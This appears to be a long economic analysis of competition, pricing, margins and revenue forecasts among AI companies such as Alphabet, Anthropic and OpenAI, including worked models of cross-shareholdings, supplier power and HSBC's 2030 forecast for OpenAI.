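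Alphabet might still earn a lower return on its new investment than on its old. It plans to spend about $500 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and 2027, nearly twice the $265 billion of operating assets that the CMA counted in 2024. To earn 42% on the new capital, as Google Services did on the old, Alphabet would need another $210 billion of profit a year, on top of its present operating profit of about $162 billion. To cover a 12.5% cost of capital, it would need only about $63 billion more a year. An increase between those two figures would leave Alphabet dominant but with falling returns. In the third quarter, its operating income grew 30% while its capital spending more than doubled.

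### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and xAI

Microsoft, like Google, can offer AI as a feature of its other products. Companies that already trust Microsoft with their email and documents can add Copilot without approving a new supplier, which is the slowest step in changing assistants. The low take-up so far shows that this advantage hasn't been decisive, but buyers can still threaten to switch to Copilot when they negotiate prices with OpenAI.

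Meta can offer an assistant to more than three billion people through WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Evans wrote in February that Meta's assistant was gaining users quickly even though people in the industry considered its latest model a fiasco. Sensor Tower estimated its share of users at under 5%, but a count of separate apps and websites may miss people who use Meta AI inside WhatsApp. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it has the same reason as Google to give AI away. Meta matters mainly because it further limits what any provider can charge casual users.

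Amazon earns from AI mostly by renting out computing, including on chips of its own design. A price war among model developers doesn't hurt that business much and may help it, because cheaper models attract more use. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, adds to the pressure on model prices, and companies that adopt it still need computing to run it.

Apple has so far chosen to buy a frontier model rather than compete with one. Its bargaining power comes from the iPhone, because it can make Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete to reach iPhone owners and keep much of the value of that access, whichever model is best. An assistant that became indispensable to those owners would weaken Apple's position, so Apple has reason to prevent any supplier from becoming too strong.

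xAI has neither an office suite nor a phone, though it can reach people through the social network X. It mainly brings capital, now as part of SpaceX, and a willingness to spend it on catching up. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor shows how quickly a rich company can buy the customers and data it lacks. For a would-be monopolist, entry by a company that doesn't need to make money soon is particularly unwelcome.

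### Rivals that own and supply each other

Several of these companies have a financial interest in the firms they compete with. Court filings in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights or a board seat. Google also sells computing power to Anthropic and offers Claude to its cloud customers. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and the following month it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2025. In February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and in April it announced another $5 billion for Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to follow.

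Economists have long worried that a company with a stake in a competitor will compete less hard. If Google raises Gemini's price, some customers leave, but it recovers part of the loss on those who go to Claude. For each customer who leaves, Google gets back

D × (s × m + k)

Here D is the proportion of departing customers who choose Claude, s is Google's share of Anthropic, m is Anthropic's profit per customer, and k is Google's profit from supplying the computing each customer uses.

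Suppose a fifth of the subscribers who leave Gemini switch to Claude, and Anthropic makes $10 a month on each. Google's share of that, through its stake in Anthropic, is $1.40. If Anthropic also buys $8 of computing from Google for each customer, Google makes about $3 on it at Google Cloud's 36% operating margin. Google therefore recovers an average of 0.2 × ($1.40 + $3), or 88 cents, for each subscriber who leaves Gemini. If it makes $10 a month on a Gemini subscriber, each departure costs it $9.12 instead of $10, which gives it only a weak reason to raise prices. Most of the 88 cents comes from selling computing, so a supply contract can soften competition more than a shareholding does.

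The effect is larger where two products are closer substitutes and the stake is bigger. If half of Copilot's departing customers chose ChatGPT, and the profits were the same as in Google's case, Microsoft would recover 0.5 × ($2.70 + $3), or $2.85. That might make Microsoft less eager to undercut OpenAI. But OpenAI and Anthropic have no such stakes in their investors, so they have a full incentive to take customers from those investors.

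So far these investments have probably done more to create competition than to soften it. Anthropic needed enormous amounts of money and computing to become a serious competitor to OpenAI, and Google and Amazon supplied much of both. In 2025, while Microsoft and OpenAI were renegotiating how to share revenue and profit, JPMorgan described their partnership as "complicated" (Lichtenberg). Microsoft now also sells Anthropic's Claude, which suggests that its investment in OpenAI has not led it to protect OpenAI from its nearest competitor.

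The danger is greater when computing capacity is scarce. In July Pichai said that Google could not meet the demand for its models, so every TPU it lets Anthropic use is one it cannot use for Gemini. Such a supplier can hold back a competitor by being slow to offer it more capacity, without raising a price or breaking a contract. Anthropic also uses Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, which gives it some protection that smaller developers with a single supplier lack.

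Regulators have mostly allowed these arrangements. The CMA decided in 2024 that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation, and Mehta declined even to make Google report its AI investments to the enforcers. Google also owns part of SpaceX, the company that makes Grok. One analyst attributed Alphabet's $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings in the third quarter to that stake (Gerut).

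## Prices, profit margins and what suppliers take

Rivals limit what an AI company can charge, but that limit may be close to the company's costs or far above them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about 85 cents left from each dollar of revenue after paying for the computing that served its customers. It still made an operating loss, so a wide margin over computing costs doesn't guarantee a profit. OpenAI was much further from breaking even, losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter.

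### When prices fall to marginal cost

Bertrand competition drives the price down to marginal cost only if the sellers' products are identical and each seller has enough capacity to serve the customers it wins. Suppose two companies sell identical answers that cost $1 each to produce, and customers want 100 million answers a day and will pay up to $3 for each. If each company could produce all 100 million, the one with the slightly lower price would get every sale, so they would undercut each other until the price fell to $1. If each can produce only 40 million, both can sell everything they make at $3, so neither gains by cutting its price.

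If each company can instead produce 60 million answers a day, it can always charge $3, sell the 40 million answers that its rival has no capacity for, and earn $80 million a day above cost. Selling 60 million answers at any price below $2.33 would earn less than that, so neither company goes below $2.33. In 1897 the economist Francis Edgeworth noticed that prices in such a market may never settle. The companies undercut each other down to $2.33, one of them raises its price back to $3, and the cycle starts again.

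Companies also choose how much capacity to build. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that if firms build capacity first and compete on price afterwards, they can end up charging the same prices as firms that choose how much to supply. Three equal firms would then keep a sizeable margin even if their products were identical.

Differences between products also protect margins. In the earlier example of two assistants, the keenest fans of each would pay T dollars a month more for their favourite. This version leaves out network effects, and each company has half the customers. If one company raises its price by $1, it earns $1 more from each customer it keeps but loses the margin on those who leave, who make up 1/(2T) of the whole market. The gain and the loss balance when the margin equals T. If T is $5 and an assistant costs $16 a month to run, both companies charge $21.

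Computing capacity was scarce in 2026. Google could not meet demand for its models in July, and Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter. Products also differed, but not enough to make customers loyal. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the company-research firm Sacra, businesses often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is better. The profile also cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

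Scarcity is the less dependable protection, because every large AI company is adding capacity. New capacity could even push prices below the full cost of an answer. Suppose an answer costs $1, including 80 cents of chip rent that the company must pay whether or not it uses the chips. If some of those chips are idle, any price above 20 cents is better than no sale. The danger is greatest if several companies' data centres open just as demand slows.

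### Prices for older abilities and for the newest models

The price of a given level of ability has fallen steeply for years. Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4's output by 92% in under 18 months after its release in March 2023, while making the model better and faster. Goldstein and Salib compare OpenAI's o3, at $10 per million input tokens, with the more capable GPT-5, at $1.25 in August 2025. Most of that drop came before GPT-5, when OpenAI cut o3's own price by 80%, to $2.

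Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. Hao and Merrill (2026) quote the estimate in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* but warn that he has an agenda. Prices in 2026 at least suggest that the cost is falling, since an open-weight model that scored almost as well as Claude Fable 5 in August had a list price 70% lower.

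The newest models have not become steadily cheaper. Anthropic's most expensive generally available model cost $15 per million input tokens in August 2025 (Opus 4.1) and $5 that November (Opus 4.5). In autumn 2026 the most expensive was Fable 5.1, at $10. A customer who always wanted the best model therefore saw the price fall by two-thirds and then double. Sacra lists the autumn prices of three Claude models, which imply the following costs for a job that reads two million tokens and writes 100,000:

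| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $5 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $10 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $25 |

Fable can still be the cheapest of the three for hard tasks. If Fable succeeds on the first attempt and Sonnet needs six, Sonnet's attempts cost $30 in total, and someone has to check the five failures.

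Prices below the top end of the market fell again in the second half of 2026. OpenAI cut its API prices sharply, and its inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna was the third most used model on OpenRouter in mid-August, when Claude Opus 5 was ninth. Opus 5.5 costs a fifth less than Opus 4.5 did a year earlier. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

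That is only about 3.4% of what its third-quarter revenue would have been without the price cuts. With the same usage, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. The full effect may be larger, because a cut made late in the quarter would barely show in these figures. Still, a company in a price war would have lost far more revenue.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus gives a half-year operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion. The second quarter was better than the half-year total suggests, because it brought the company's first operating profit, as Williams (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts that profit at $974 million. Together with the amended prospectus of November, these figures give Anthropic's results for each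 quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Other operating costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating profit | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Short-term computing was not the only reason for the return to a loss. Anthropic's costs in the third quarter also included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching charitable donations, according to Sacra. Without them it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted margin that leaves out such donations and the shares it gives employees. This fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because of the short-term computing. (Paying staff in shares is still a cost to the other shareholders, so the adjusted margin flatters the company.)

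Anthropic's prospectus reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of that loss to an accounting charge, mostly for convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. For example, a company might borrow $1 billion through notes that convert into ten million shares worth $100 each. If the shares rise to $400, the company owes its noteholders shares worth $4 billion. Under the accounting method Anthropic uses, the $3 billion increase counts as a loss, although no cash has left the company.

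Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, which made its notes much more valuable. The resulting charge reflects a real cost, because the noteholders will own shares they bought at a lower price. But that cost comes from how Anthropic raised money, and the charge would have been smaller if investors had valued the business less. Mowshowitz adds that the notes have effectively already converted. Other non-operating items account for about $7.7 billion of the net loss.

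Far more of OpenAI's losses come from operations. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's reported 2025 accounts show an operating loss of $20.92 billion, with costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion, so it spent $2.60 per dollar of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending about $2.09, judging by its adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Anthropic spent $1.03 per dollar of revenue in the same quarter. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's adjusted figure leaves out some costs and the two companies count partner sales differently.

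### Two versions of gross margin

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers in the first half. Subtracting this cost from revenue leaves a gross margin of about 85%. The figure surprised people who thought AI companies sold tokens at a loss, which explains the title of Palazzolo's article, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

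Kahn also reports that the cost of serving tokens rose 135% in a year. That implies a cost of about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.163 billion, and a gross margin of only about 12%. Revenue then grew fourteenfold while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled. Under Bertrand competition, Anthropic would have had to pass nearly all of that improvement on to customers, but it evidently kept a large part. In 2024, by contrast, Korinek and Vipra cited many observers who thought the leading companies' prices barely covered their variable costs.

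Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026), a data company, used computing data to estimate Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. The two estimates differ mainly in which computing they count. If all $8.9 billion of Anthropic's computing in the first half had gone to serving customers, the margin would have been 45%. But serving customers cost at most 27% of that sum, so most of it evidently went to research and training. This split strengthens the case that AI has the costs of a natural monopoly.

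An 85% margin would normally indicate great market power. If $2.4 billion is a fair measure of marginal cost, the Lerner index is 0.85, and a company charging its most profitable price would lose only about 1.2% of its sales if it raised that price by 1%. So small a loss is hard to believe when customers can send their requests to OpenAI instead.

Scarcity is a better explanation. When a company's chips are all busy, serving one more customer means renting extra chips at the short-term price or taking them away from research. Either option costs more per answer than the average under older contracts. Anthropic therefore probably had a higher marginal cost and less market power than its accounts suggest. Part of the 85% could disappear once chips are plentiful.

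### Whether each model pays for itself

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a 2025 interview that an AI company can make money on every model and still report growing losses. His illustration used round numbers close to these and left out the cost of running the models:

| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next one | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
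| 2023 | – | $0.1bn | −$0.1bn |
| 2024 | $0.2bn | $1bn | −$0.8bn |
| 2025 | $2bn | $10bn | −$8bn |

Every model earns twice what it cost, but the company loses more each year because the next model costs ten times as much. In general, if each model earns *m* times its training cost and the cost of training grows by a factor of *g* each year, then

annual result = cost of the last model × (*m* − *g*)

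With *m* at 2, the company loses money when *g* is 10 and makes money as soon as *g* falls below 2.

Anthropic spent about $7.4 billion on computing in 2025. In the first half of 2026, it had $13.9 billion left after the cost of serving customers, and about $9 billion after sales, administration and everything else except research. Kahn says computing for research cost $9.7 billion, but EconoTimes reports only $8.945 billion for all computing, so Kahn's figure is presumably the entire research budget, including pay. Subtracting it from the $9 billion leaves the $0.7 billion operating loss.

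So the models that Anthropic developed in 2025 seem to have earned back the cost of that year's computing within about five months. This estimate is slightly too favorable because it leaves out researchers' pay in 2025 and includes sales of models that Anthropic finished in 2026. Even so, the first half of Amodei's argument looks right for Anthropic. OpenAI has not published enough detail for the same calculation.

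The weakness in Amodei's arithmetic is that it holds *m* at 2 when the company stops increasing its spending and *g* falls, even though *m* depends on rivals. If they keep training better models, a company that spends less will soon have an outdated product and lower earnings. The company could not have kept the $9 billion a half-year by cancelling its research. If competition is strong enough, *m* will fall until each model earns back only its cost plus a normal return.

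Some research spending is therefore a running cost, and the rest is investment in growth. Suppose a company earns $18 billion a year before research and spends $20 billion on research. The underlying business makes $13 billion a year if keeping its present customers takes $5 billion of that research, but only $2 billion if it takes $16 billion. Outsiders cannot see how much of the spending goes to keeping customers and how much to growth. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to its models falling behind OpenAI's, and this suggests that the running cost is high.

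A company can earn monopoly returns while continually doing research, as Google has. But its search rivals have never forced it to replace its main product every few months.

### What chip makers and clouds take

Even a company with no rivals can lose much of its profit to a supplier. Suppose customers would buy 12 billion AI tasks a year if they were free, and each $1 increase in price reduces sales by 1 billion. The chips needed for each task cost $2 to make, and there are no other costs. A monopolist facing this demand earns the most profit by setting its price halfway between its own cost per task and $12, the price at which nobody would buy.

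If the AI company can buy chips at cost, it therefore charges $7. If the chip maker is a monopolist too, the chip maker charges $7 per task, and the AI company pays that and charges $9.50. If the chip maker has a monopoly but many AI companies compete, they charge customers exactly what they pay for chips:

| Who has a monopoly | Price per task | Tasks sold | AI companies' profit | Chip maker's profit |
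|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company only | $7.00 | 5bn | $25bn | $0 |
| Both | $9.50 | 2.5bn | $6.25bn | $12.5bn |
| Chip maker only | $7.00 | 5bn | $0 | $25bn |

If the chip maker and the AI company are both monopolists, the AI company keeps a quarter of what it could have earned, and customers pay more. The two firms could do better by agreeing on a quantity and a fixed payment, but they would still have to bargain over how to split the profit. The chip maker earns most when AI companies compete, so it has good reason to help new ones get started.

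Nvidia once came close to that position. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that it had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Goldstein and Salib think the markets for chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than the market for models. They don't predict who will win in those markets, because high margins have drawn AMD, Intel and Google into competition with Nvidia.

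Cloud providers have also taken a large share of AI revenue. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, and close to half of its total costs, went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Half of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs is $17 billion, so Microsoft probably received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from its customers. Microsoft had to buy the chips and run the data centres, so much of this was not profit.

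Some of Microsoft's income from OpenAI has come from a share of revenue, reportedly 20% under their earlier agreement. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue, that would have been about $2.6 billion. A revenue share can take most of a company's profit, and it is owed even when the company makes a loss. If a company spends 75 cents to earn each dollar, for example, a partner that takes 20% of revenue gets four-fifths of the profit.

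Anthropic spent 57% of its revenue on computing in the first nine months of 2026, even though it has several suppliers. Its revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third. At the second-quarter ratio, it would have spent about $1.7 billion less in the third quarter. Extra research may explain some of the difference, but much of it is presumably due to the higher price of short-term capacity. So scarce chips keep AI prices up, but the chips' owners collect part of the benefit.

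Cloud providers also take a cut of sales. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's 85% gross margin may not account for their cut.

AI companies are trying to keep more of their revenue. Anthropic has started to buy chips for data centres that other companies run (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost. Anthropic also has a team of 15 working on its own chip. Owning equipment should raise Anthropic's profit margin by removing cloud providers' markup, but the company will also need far more capital. If it spends $100 billion on equipment to save $10 billion a year in rent, and its capital costs 10% a year, the cost of capital cancels the saving, even before depreciation.

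### How much a monopolist would spend on training

Competition and suppliers both complicate the question of whether AI companies spend too much on training. Hao and Merrill set competition aside and ask what a monopolist would do. In their model, a company chooses the number of parameters *n*, the number of training tokens *d* and the number of tokens it sells, *t*. Its profit is

*t* × (ω f(*q*) − δ*t*) − (6*nd* + 2*nt*) / E

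The first bracket is the price per token. It rises with the model's quality, *q*, and falls as the company sells more. The constants ω and δ set the strength of the two effects. The second part is the cost of computing, where E is the number of calculations a dollar buys. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each training token, and answering takes two for each token sold. A company that sells three times as many tokens as it trained on therefore spends as much on answering as on training. A larger model costs more to train and makes every answer more expensive.

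A model's quality improves only if its parameters and data grow together, and the returns diminish as they grow. Each customer buys only if the model is good enough for their work. The function f(*q*) describes how many more customers a better model attracts, and a number called γ determines its shape. At γ = −1, each improvement in quality raises the price as much as the last one did. At γ = 0, which Hao and Merrill treat as a reasonable default, each improvement brings less benefit than the last.

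With plenty of data and γ at 0, the most profitable training budget can grow at most about 4.11-fold a year. This limit is the product of two annual gains estimated by Epoch AI, threefold from better methods and 1.37-fold from better hardware. At γ = −1, the limit is 7.59-fold. Actual training computing has grown about fivefold a year, so the two researchers conclude that companies are spending too fast unless γ is about −0.77 or lower.

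This comparison seems mistaken because the limit of 4.11 applies to spending, whereas Epoch AI's fivefold growth is in computing. If a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing each year, spending has to grow only about 3.65-fold for computing to grow fivefold. That is below the limit, so the model does not clearly indicate overspending even at γ = 0.

The conclusion about stalled hardware is more certain, because spending and computing would then grow at the same rate. The limit would be between 3 and 4.66, so fivefold growth would be too fast at any γ in that range. If companies run short of training data instead, better hardware should reduce their spending, because each training run would cost less and a larger model would not help.

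Hao and Merrill acknowledge that competition could change these results. Rivals lower the price a company can charge for a better model, which makes training less profitable, but they also make it riskier to stop training. Suppose two companies each earn $20 billion a year above the cost of serving customers, and a better model would cost $10 billion and raise their combined earnings from $40 billion to $46 billion. A monopolist would not build that model, because it would add only $6 billion in earnings.

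If only one of two companies builds the model, it takes customers from the other and earns $36 billion, or $26 billion after paying for the model, while its rival drops to $10 billion. If both build it, each earns $23 billion and keeps $13 billion. Each is better off building it whatever the other does, so both end up with $13 billion instead of the $20 billion each would earn if neither built it. Spending that would be foolish for a monopolist can therefore be sensible for each of several rivals, even though it lowers their combined profit.

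The model also leaves out the possibility that better AI speeds up research, or that customers value each gain in quality more than the last. Either would justify more spending.

### Ten trillion dollars of revenue at a 1% margin

Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario in which competition leaves AI companies with high revenue but thin profit margins. The world economy grows by 10% a year, from about $110 trillion today to $672 trillion by 2045. By then, four AI companies have automated about 6% of it, and each takes in $10 trillion a year. Rivals at the frontier and fast followers keep prices barely above the cost of running the models, so margins are about 1%, similar to those of American grocery stores.

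Each company would then make $100 billion a year, about as much as Apple or Google makes now, but this would be a smaller share of the world economy. Most of the benefit of AI would go to customers. Goldstein and Salib think wealth might even be more equal than it is today, though they warn that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could take the surplus instead. They offer the scenario as one possibility among many.

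Such thin margins would work only for companies that own very little. At a 10% cost of capital, $100 billion of profit covers the cost of $1 trillion of capital, which is 10 cents of capital for each dollar of revenue. Alphabet had about 76 cents of operating assets per dollar of revenue in 2024. An AI company with the same ratio would need a margin of about 7.6% just to cover its cost of capital. The four companies would therefore have to rent nearly all their data centres, as Anthropic has mostly done so far, and the rent would have to include a return for the owners.

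The 1% profit margin would also have to be calculated after training costs. If the companies charged only slightly more than the cost of running their models, each would have to fund all its research from $100 billion. Each company would have costs of $9.9 trillion, so a 1% increase in those costs would wipe out almost its entire profit.

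## How forecasters turn user penetration into revenue

Estimating AI profits requires forecasting revenue as well as margins, because a 1% margin on $10 trillion of revenue and a 20% margin on $500 billion both yield $100 billion. Forecasts of OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue in 2030 range from about $200 billion to almost $700 billion. Journalists have described one of these forecasts in unusual detail. It comes from a model of OpenAI that the British bank HSBC updated in November 2025, which starts with the number of people who will use ChatGPT.

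### From people to dollars

A forecaster can estimate an AI company's annual revenue as

P × u × s × (q × p + a) + b × B

The first part is revenue from consumers. *P* is the population, *u* is penetration (here, the share of the population that uses any AI assistant) and *s* is the share of those users who use this company's assistant. Their product is the company's number of users. A fraction *q* of its users pay an annual subscription price *p*, and the average user also brings in *a* dollars of advertising. The second part is revenue from businesses. *B* is everything businesses spend on AI models, and *b* is the company's share of it.

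Suppose there are 5 billion adults, half of them use an assistant, and 60% of those use this company's. It then has 1.5 billion users. If 8% of them pay $200 a year, subscriptions bring in an average of $16 per user. If advertising adds $4 per user, consumer revenue is $30 billion a year. If businesses spend $200 billion a year on AI and the company gets 30% of that, it earns another $60 billion in revenue.

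Errors compound in the consumer part. A forecaster who overestimates penetration, market share, paying share and price by 20% each will predict more than twice the actual subscription revenue (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). The inputs also affect each other. If raising the price from $200 to $240 reduces the paying share from 10% to 8%, subscription revenue per user falls from $20 to $19.20.

### HSBC's 3 billion users

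HSBC forecast OpenAI's own users directly, without estimating penetration and market share separately. These are its main inputs:

| | Late 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's users | 0.8bn | 3bn |
| Paying share | 5% | 10% |
| Paying users | 40m | 300m |
| OpenAI's share of the consumer market | 71% | 56% |
| OpenAI's share of the business market | 50% | 37% |

The bank put the number of users on an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. In the most common version, the ratio

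users / (ceiling − users)

grows by the same factor every year. Suppose the ceiling is 4 billion. The ratio is 0.25 at 0.8 billion users and 3 at 3 billion, so it has to grow twelvefold in five years, or by a factor of 1.64 a year. The number of users would then be 1.17 billion after one year, 1.61 billion after two and 2.1 billion after three. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, so on this part of the forecast it is keeping up.

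The later growth in users may be harder to achieve than it looks. The bank equated 3 billion users with 44% of adults outside China, and *OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025) gives the corresponding figure for 2025 as 10%. But 3 billion is 44% of 6.8 billion, and only about 5 billion adults will live outside China in 2030. Both percentages seem to be shares of nearly the whole population outside China, including children. As a share of adults there, 3 billion is about 60%, so the forecast has much less margin for error.

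HSBC also expected AI subscriptions to become as common as Microsoft 365 subscriptions, according to ITdaily's *OpenAI Needs more than 200 Billion Dollars by 2030* (2025). But employers pay for most Microsoft 365 subscriptions, while most of the 300 million subscribers in HSBC's forecast would be paying with their own money.

### Whose $129 billion

Some accounts of the model give OpenAI far more revenue than HSBC forecast. ITdaily reports that consumers would bring OpenAI $129 billion a year by 2030 and businesses $386 billion, for a total of $515 billion. But Lichtenberg puts HSBC's forecast for OpenAI at just over $213 billion, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Just $200 Billion Away From Still Losing Money, HSBC Says* puts it at about $215 billion.

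The discrepancy disappears if $129 billion and $386 billion are the revenues of the whole market:

- consumers: 56% of $129 billion = $72 billion
- businesses: 37% of $386 billion = $143 billion
- total: $215 billion

The Financial Times, which first reported the model's details, supports this reading. It describes the $129 billion as total consumer AI revenue and lists OpenAI's market shares separately.

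Two-thirds of the $215 billion therefore depends on how much businesses spend on AI and how much of that spending OpenAI wins, not on the S-curve. HSBC's figure of 3 billion users received most of the attention, but in its model those users supply only $72 billion, or $24 each.

The $24 per user can be roughly divided between subscriptions and advertising. HSBC assumed that AI companies would take 2% of the digital advertising market, or $24 billion. If OpenAI also gets 56% of that, it earns $13.4 billion from advertising, or about $4.50 per user. If the rest comes from subscriptions, its 300 million subscribers pay $58.8 billion, or about $16 a month each. The true split may differ, because the Financial Times attributes $87 billion of the consumer market to "search" without explaining the label.

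### More users or more subscribers

HSBC estimated that an extra 500 million users would add $36 billion to its forecast of OpenAI's revenue between 2025 and 2030. Raising the share of users who pay from 10% to 20% would add $194 billion.

Both amounts are totals for the whole period, although Lichtenberg doesn't say so for the second. If it were for 2030 alone, the extra 300 million subscribers would each have to pay almost $650 that year, more than three times the price the model implies.

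A 1% increase in the number of users adds about $2.2 billion in revenue, and a 1% increase in the paying share adds about $1.9 billion. The two are close because subscription revenue is users times paying share times price. Users add slightly more because those who don't pay still see advertisements. The paying share appears to matter five times as much as the number of users because HSBC doubled the share but raised the number of users by only a sixth.

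The paying share deserves more attention than the number of users because it has more room to change. Doubling OpenAI's 3 billion users would require more people than there are adults outside China. The paying share could conceivably reach 20% or stay at 8%. With HSBC's other assumptions unchanged, a share of 8% would cut 2030 revenue by about $12 billion.

### Adding Google to the model

HSBC allowed for some competition by lowering OpenAI's share of the consumer market from 71% to 56%. But it left Google out of that market, giving single-digit shares to Anthropic and xAI and 22% to unnamed others. According to Sensor Tower, Gemini had almost 28% of the world's assistant users by May 2026.

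Suppose Google takes 28% of consumer revenue in 2030 and everyone else's share shrinks in proportion. OpenAI's then falls from 56% to about 40%. The table shows what this costs OpenAI, and what happens if its business share and its prices fall too:

| Assumption, added to those above it | Consumers | Businesses | OpenAI's revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC's forecast | $72bn | $143bn | $215bn |
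| Google takes 28% of consumer revenue | $52bn | $143bn | $195bn |
| OpenAI's business share is 25%, not 37% | $52bn | $97bn | $149bn |
| Prices are a quarter lower, except for advertising | $41bn | $72bn | $114bn |

Losing consumers to Gemini does OpenAI relatively little damage. Each percentage point of the consumer market is worth $1.3 billion and each point of the business market $3.9 billion, so OpenAI loses three times as much for each point it gives up to a rival that sells to companies. The last row probably overstates the loss, since lower prices would attract more use, but it shows that competition can shrink the market as well as OpenAI's share of it.

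A 25% business share is not especially pessimistic. If about half of OpenAI's $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 came from businesses, and PitchBook is right that businesses supply 80% of Anthropic's revenue, OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined business revenue was already only about 27%. Counting OpenAI's partner sales in full, as Anthropic does, might raise that to about a third. Including Google's and Microsoft's sales would lower it.

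HSBC already assumes in several of its inputs that OpenAI dominates. In its forecast, OpenAI's assistant reaches 60% of adults outside China, and the company earns more from consumers than all its rivals combined and takes more than a third of business spending. HSBC also doesn't lower any of OpenAI's prices to account for Google giving a similar product away. The $215 billion is therefore not evidence that OpenAI will be dominant, because the figure depends on that assumption.

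### Revenue per user in 2026

OpenAI's consumer revenue per user is already close to HSBC's forecast for 2030. In June, PitchBook estimated that consumers supplied 50–60% of OpenAI's revenue. Over the third quarter, OpenAI's annualized revenue grew 77% and its business revenue 107%, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *OpenAI披露年化收入僅500億美元 低於早前預期*. These figures imply that consumers supplied 42–53% of the roughly $50 billion of annualized revenue at the end of September, or $21–27 billion. Divided among 1.2 billion weekly users, that is $17–22 each per year, compared with HSBC's $24.

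The paying share has also risen faster than HSBC's forecast required, from about 5% to about 8% in a year. If OpenAI's 100 million subscribers account for all its consumer revenue except advertising, they pay an average of $16–21 a month. Some of them may be employees whose companies pay, which would make the average consumer price lower. Keeping up that price will get harder as OpenAI expands, because the next 1.8 billion users will mostly live in poorer countries than the first 1.2 billion, and fewer of them will be able to spend $16 a month.

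OpenAI's advertising revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year in August, in less than 200 days and with tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a day of heavy online shopping, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

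Cyber Monday is one of the best days of the year for selling advertisements, so annualizing its results overstates the size of the business. The $2 billion rate, about $1.70 per user, is a better starting point. OpenAI would have to increase it by about 60% a year to reach HSBC's forecast of $13.4 billion in 2030. That seems achievable, given that OpenAI doubled its advertising revenue in about three months.

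However, advertisers will keep buying only if the ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn about not getting results from ChatGPT ads a few days before OpenAI announced its $1 billion milestone. Companies often try new advertising channels with money set aside for experiments. The second year's sales will be more informative because advertisers will then know what their first ads achieved.

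### $50 billion or $70 billion

Forecasters also need to know a company's current revenue, and OpenAI's was in dispute in autumn 2026. Partner sales explain part of the gap between the $70 billion reported in September and the $50 billion reported in October, but *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) describes a more complicated history.

In mid-August, reporters put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $40 billion. That figure included income from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, although OpenAI had stopped receiving that income around April. According to one of the accounts Dina collects, the September figure was a single investor's estimate. The investor made it after Friar said annualized revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

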